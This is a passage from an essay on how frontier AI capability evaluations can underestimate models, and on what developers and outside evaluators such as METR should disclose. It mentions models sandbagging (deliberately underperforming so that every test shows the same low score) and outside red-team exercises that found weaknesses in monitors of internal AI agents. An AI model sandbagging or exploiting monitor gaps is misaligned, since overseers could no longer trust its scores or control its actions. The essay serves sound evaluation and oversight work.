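A flawed test can also produce a score that is too high. If evaluators try fifty prompts on the same tasks and report the best result, part of the apparent improvement may be luck, or advice that helps only with those tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist meant to prevent this while still getting the most out of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group of governments that includes the UK, adds practical details and refers to the same protocol. Together they suggest roughly this procedure:

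1. Choose a baseline and decide how to analyze the results.
2. Divide the tasks into three separate sets. Two to five are for exploration, and of the rest, about 70–80% are for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.
3. Run a small pilot on the exploration tasks and read the transcripts by hand. The scores should be close to those that the developer or others have published. A large gap may mean that something is wrong with the way the model is being run.
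4. Fix obvious failures, then improve the prompts, tools and scaffold on the tuning tasks. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
5. Freeze the setup and run it on the evaluation tasks, which nobody should have looked at during tuning.
6. Report what didn't work as well as what did.

AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

Reading transcripts matters because a success rate can't show why runs failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals, faulty tool use, and mistakes characteristic of particular models. METR (2024) proposed separating failures that better elicitation could fix from those that reflect real limits, but called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

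Keeping a set of tasks for the end makes the final result less precise, because it rests on fewer tasks. AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks, so 20–30% of them would be about 14 to 21. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be 11 to 13 percentage points. The network says the 20–30% range is only a rule of thumb.

Judging a model only on tasks that testers haven't tuned for may underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve against a single target. A score on those tasks estimates how well a general method works on a new target, but a criminal attacking one company can spend weeks adjusting the prompt and tools to that company, just as an adaptive attack is adjusted to one defense. If the threat model includes such an attacker, testers should also tune on individual tasks and report those results separately. They can use what they learn about each target as part of the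 attack, as long as nobody gives the agent the answer.

### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking whether a model's "reach" (the hardest tasks it can solve) has stopped rising with more compute. This resembles Carlini and colleagues' advice to double the number of attack steps.

Evaluators can confirm such a budget only by testing beyond it, and they may have to find it again for each model. They also have to check that a plateau is real. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits and timeouts can flatten a curve even when more tokens would have helped. In their own tests, they repeated every run in which a single model response hit the time limit. When a curve had no plateau within the tested budget, they labeled it "Beyond tested" instead of estimating a ceiling.

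A scaffold can also flatten the curve. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* found that search agents given more room in a single run tended to explore too little. In VentureBeat's *Google's new framework helps AI agents spend their compute and tool budget*, the researchers said that more resources alone don't guarantee better results. Their remedy is a scaffold that tracks the budget and divides it between going deeper and trying alternatives.

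More computation can even lower a model's score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 thinking tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. A model that shows a skill with a smaller budget still has that skill if it scores worse with a larger one, so evaluators should report the best score across all the budgets they tested.

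Long runs take a lot of compute, so evaluators would like to predict their results from short ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at one million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. But the short runs can't replace the full evaluation, because it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

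Jorgensen and colleagues also found that the number of tokens needed for success on any one task varies fairly little. If a task usually takes about 30 million tokens, ten runs of 3 million each will probably all fail. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that saves money by ending tests once an estimate is stable and continuing those where it is still uncertain. Evaluators can use it to judge when they have enough runs at a given token budget, but if that budget is too small, the estimate will be too low even if it is precise.

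### An invented example

Suppose a developer gives an agent 40 hacking tasks and will tighten its safeguards if the agent can solve 30%. Each task gets one run of up to 10 million tokens. The evaluator notes when each success came:

| Tokens used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 2 (5%) |
| 2.5 million | 4 (10%) |
| 5 million | 6 (15%) |
| 10 million | 8 (20%) |

The final score is below the threshold, but the agent has solved two more tasks with every doubling of the token budget. If this continued, it would solve 14 tasks, or 35%, at 80 million tokens.

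The evaluator starts with the 32 failed transcripts. The agent ran out of tokens in 22, refused in four, and gave a wrong answer in four. In the other two, a tool broke. The evaluator repairs the tool and repeats those two runs, then repeats the four refused runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For simplicity, suppose all six runs fail again, this time with wrong answers.

The next step is to continue the 22 unfinished runs. If the trend holds, one doubling should bring two more successes, but it could easily bring none by chance. If each unfinished run is equally likely to succeed, the probability of that is

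(1 − 2/22)²² ≈ 12%

Three doublings should bring six successes, and the probability of seeing none falls to

(1 − 6/22)²² ≈ 0.1%

So the evaluator continues to 80 million tokens. At AISI's maximum rate of $60 per 50 million tokens, all 22 would cost about $2,000 in total, a small expense compared with the harm of releasing a dangerous model by mistake.

If the agent solves six more tasks, the original test was too weak. The agent has then passed the threshold, and the evaluator can recommend stronger safeguards without first finding the limit of its abilities.

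If it solves none, more tokens probably don't help this agent. That still leaves the possibility that the agent is badly designed or that its usual methods can't bring out what the model knows. These further tests could help separate the explanations:

| Test | Result pointing to a weak test | Result pointing to a weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fresh attempts of 10 million tokens on each unsolved task | Several new solutions | None |
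| A plain agent with 80 million tokens | Several new solutions | None |
| Fine-tuning on similar tasks that aren't in the test | A large, quick improvement | Little improvement |
| A full walkthrough of each unsolved task | The agent still fails because of its tools or the scoring | The agent can follow the steps but couldn't find them alone |
| The same elicitation on a model with a planted hacking skill | Testers recover little of the skill | Testers recover nearly all of it |

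One new solution from the eight fresh attempts would be ambiguous, since even a weak model sometimes gets lucky. If fine-tuning needs a lot of data to improve the model's performance, the model may have learned something new from that data.

If every test points to a weak model, the evaluator can report that the agent solves about 20% of these tasks and that none of these changes raised the figure. This would be much better evidence than the original 20%, which came from a curve that was still rising.

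### When every check passes

A model can pass all these checks and still have the capability. Most of the checks compare one elicitation method with another, so they can't detect a problem that affects every method equally. Sandbagging is one such problem, because a model that sandbags could get the same low score with a plain agent as with an elaborate one, and the curve could be flat.

A planted skill is a better check for this, but only if evaluators hide it roughly as a real one might be hidden. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

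The checks also apply only to the tasks and methods that evaluators chose. The 40 tasks might omit a kind of attack the model is good at, and a later scaffold might succeed where these agents failed.

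## Who should re-test, and what should a report disclose?

Outsiders could correct the claims about image defenses because they could examine how the defenses worked. Tramèr and colleagues got the source code for all thirteen defenses, either online or by asking, and read it for weaknesses. Before submitting their paper, they wrote to every team and offered attack code or adversarial examples so that the team could check the results. All but one team accepted that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues also published the code for every attack so that readers can run it themselves.

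Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders can test only what the developer lets them use. The main exceptions are open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune that model and try to beat OpenAI's elicitation.

### Why testers stop

Designers of a defense have little reason to keep attacking it once it seems to hold. If their attack succeeds, they change the defense and test again. If it fails, they write the paper. Even honest designers who work this way will often end up with a false result. Suppose every version of a defense is breakable, and the designers' test misses this 20% of the time, independently for each version. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

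1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 67% for five versions and 89% for ten. The paper then reports the version that passed. In practice the misses aren't independent, and the problem may be worse than this, because designers who keep revising a defense against their own attack can end up with one that stops only that attack.

Developers of frontier models face some of the same pressure. A low score on a dangerous capability lets them release the model, while a high one means a delay or expensive safeguards. They are therefore more likely to look for a bug when a score is high than when it is low.

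But developers also have a reason to elicit well that defense designers lacked, since customers pay for capable models. Companies work hard on scaffolds that improve a model's programming, and this probably carries over to tests of hacking ability. Showing that a model can help with a biological attack brings in much less money, so I expect weaker elicitation there. Developers do sometimes report unwelcome results, as OpenAI did with Astra.

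California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The fines discourage companies from breaking their safety commitments, but may also lead them to write vaguer ones.

### What outside evaluators receive

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much access can vary, even between one evaluator and one company:

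| Outside work | Material | Time | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, on image defenses | Papers and source code | No limit set by the designers | None |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | API access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | 10 business days of API access | Could review and edit |
| METR on misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | A fairly light review | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
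| METR on AI-driven acceleration, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and did |

The September terms come from METR (2026). The October terms come from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the length of the November project and the number of interviews.

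Only some of this was re-testing. In September, METR ran a small number of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models in the November project. A reviewer of the developer's records can catch a bad argument or a miscounted result, but finding out that the developer's elicitation was too weak usually takes another attempt to elicit the capability.

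Testers using an ordinary API can change the prompt, the scaffold and the budget, but they can't freely fine-tune the model. This limit matters more for biology than for AI research tasks, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse. To check a developer's claim that a model lacks dangerous biological skills, outside testers would need a version of it that almost never refuses, and preferably permission to train that version further on the developer's servers.

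Even an evaluator with good access may not be able to establish the limits of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR couldn't establish one, and the model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

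Outsiders have also attacked developers' protections directly. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, each lasting three weeks. In both, the attackers found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. These exercises are the closest equivalent to re-attacking a published defense, although the developer had to invite the attackers.

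Outside evaluators' access is improving. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access much like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members, that they have company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

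Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November project, though it accepted free tokens. It still depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator in that position might hesitate to publish harsh findings. METR's 2026 reviews suggest that this dependence hasn't stopped it from publishing criticism.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

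In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. For example, METR thought that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model had too small a sample and asked questions that were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report to rely on. It published its review of the original report alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

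The next dispute was about how much AI had sped up progress. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, "dramatic acceleration" means that progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI is plausibly the cause (summarized in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The public version of Anthropic's August report acknowledged a large speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

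Brinsa reports that a private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold, because a 2% error in the indicator would be enough to move it past. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that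 it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, judging from METR's public findings, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

Both cases were failures of disclosure, not elicitation. Anthropic had better information than it gave its readers, and an outsider noticed the difference because it had seen the private version.

### Evidence that readers can't see

METR published its own estimate on the same day as the November review, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. The public evidence is mainly a combined benchmark score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

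Readers can dispute those figures, but not most of the other evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

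Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where explicitly noted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions in the November assessment but preferred a redacted report to none.

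Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection to relying on private audits. An auditor checks a claim against a standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

Private access helps evaluators find errors in one company's evidence, but it does much less to correct a method that everyone uses. An auditor with complete access to an image defense in 2017 would probably have run the standard attacks and approved it. Because researchers published their methods and others improved on them, the field later learned that those attacks were inadequate.

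### What the frameworks promise

Under OpenAI's framework, testers aim to elicit the full capability that a relevant adversary could extract. This is a good target, but readers also need to know how close the testers came to it.

In December 2025, SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues report scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and many reserved the right to act "as appropriate".

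A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk may still need to be invented. The ratings cover written commitments, so a company could test more or less carefully than its score implies.

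Frameworks often require stronger safeguards once a capability reaches some threshold T. If elicitation is weak, the measured score will reach T late, after the model's real capability has passed it. A developer can allow for this by acting when

measured score + expected elicitation gap ≥ T

Suppose the threshold is 50% of a set of tasks, and better methods have typically added 15 points to earlier models' scores. The developer should then act when a model scores 35%. Stelling and colleagues also call for safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The gain from better methods is uncertain, but re-testing older models would provide an estimate.

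### A disclosure list

Most of the failures described so far would have been easier to spot if the original report had included a few more facts:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | One checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range, and a later one completed it |
| Which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused | The released gpt-oss model scored zero on a biology test because it refused |
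| The scaffold and its tools | Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one test from 2% to 71% |
| The token budget and any limits on time or turns | Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens |
| The number of attempts, and how they were combined | Ten attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's score on hacking puzzles from 30% to 50% |
| Methods tried, including those that failed or seemed infeasible | Xie and colleagues dismissed as impossible an attack that later broke their defense |
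| Whether the score was still rising when testing stopped | A curve that is still rising gives only a lower bound |
| The figures and uncertainty behind any verdict | "Not yet by a factor of 2" concealed an estimate just below 2 |

The disclosure can be short. For the invented hacking test in the previous section, a developer could write: "We tested the release candidate with refusals on, in our standard scaffold with a debugger, giving it one attempt per task and 10 million tokens. It solved 8 of 40 tasks. Of the 32 failures, 22 ran out of tokens, four were refusals and two came from a broken tool. The agent solved two more tasks each time the budget doubled, and we did not try fine-tuning." A reader would see that the agent could score higher than 20%.

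General warnings are less useful. In the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic warns that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Anthropic is right to say so, but the same warning could appear in a report on almost any model, however hard the testers had looked.

### Security, cost and misuse

Giving another outsider access gives attackers another way in. METR had two security incidents this year (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

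This is a good reason not to send model weights to evaluators. They can still run tests and fine-tune models on the developer's own machines, as an employee would, but the developer can then watch everything they do. The agreement should therefore protect the evaluators' right to choose their own tests.

Cost is a weaker objection. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, which is very little for a frontier developer. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so skilled evaluators are harder to find than money. If a few organizations do most of the re-testing, they may all miss the same things, whereas anyone who wanted to could attack the image defenses. Disclosing the listed items would cost almost nothing, since developers should already have these records.

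The misuse objection is strongest for biology and hacking. Publishing an attack on an image classifier does little harm, but publishing the prompts and training data that brought out a model's knowledge of pathogens could help someone misuse that knowledge. Readers can still judge how hard testers tried without seeing the prompts. A report can say that testers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 biology questions and made 20 attempts per task, and the testers can share the details only with evaluators who need to repeat the work.

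Anthropic, by contrast, made its redactions because the details could help competitors move faster. This is partly a commercial concern, though faster competitors could also make AI development more dangerous. Such information probably becomes less sensitive as methods change, so developers could agree in advance to publish it after a fixed delay. Until then, evaluators should at least be free to say which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.
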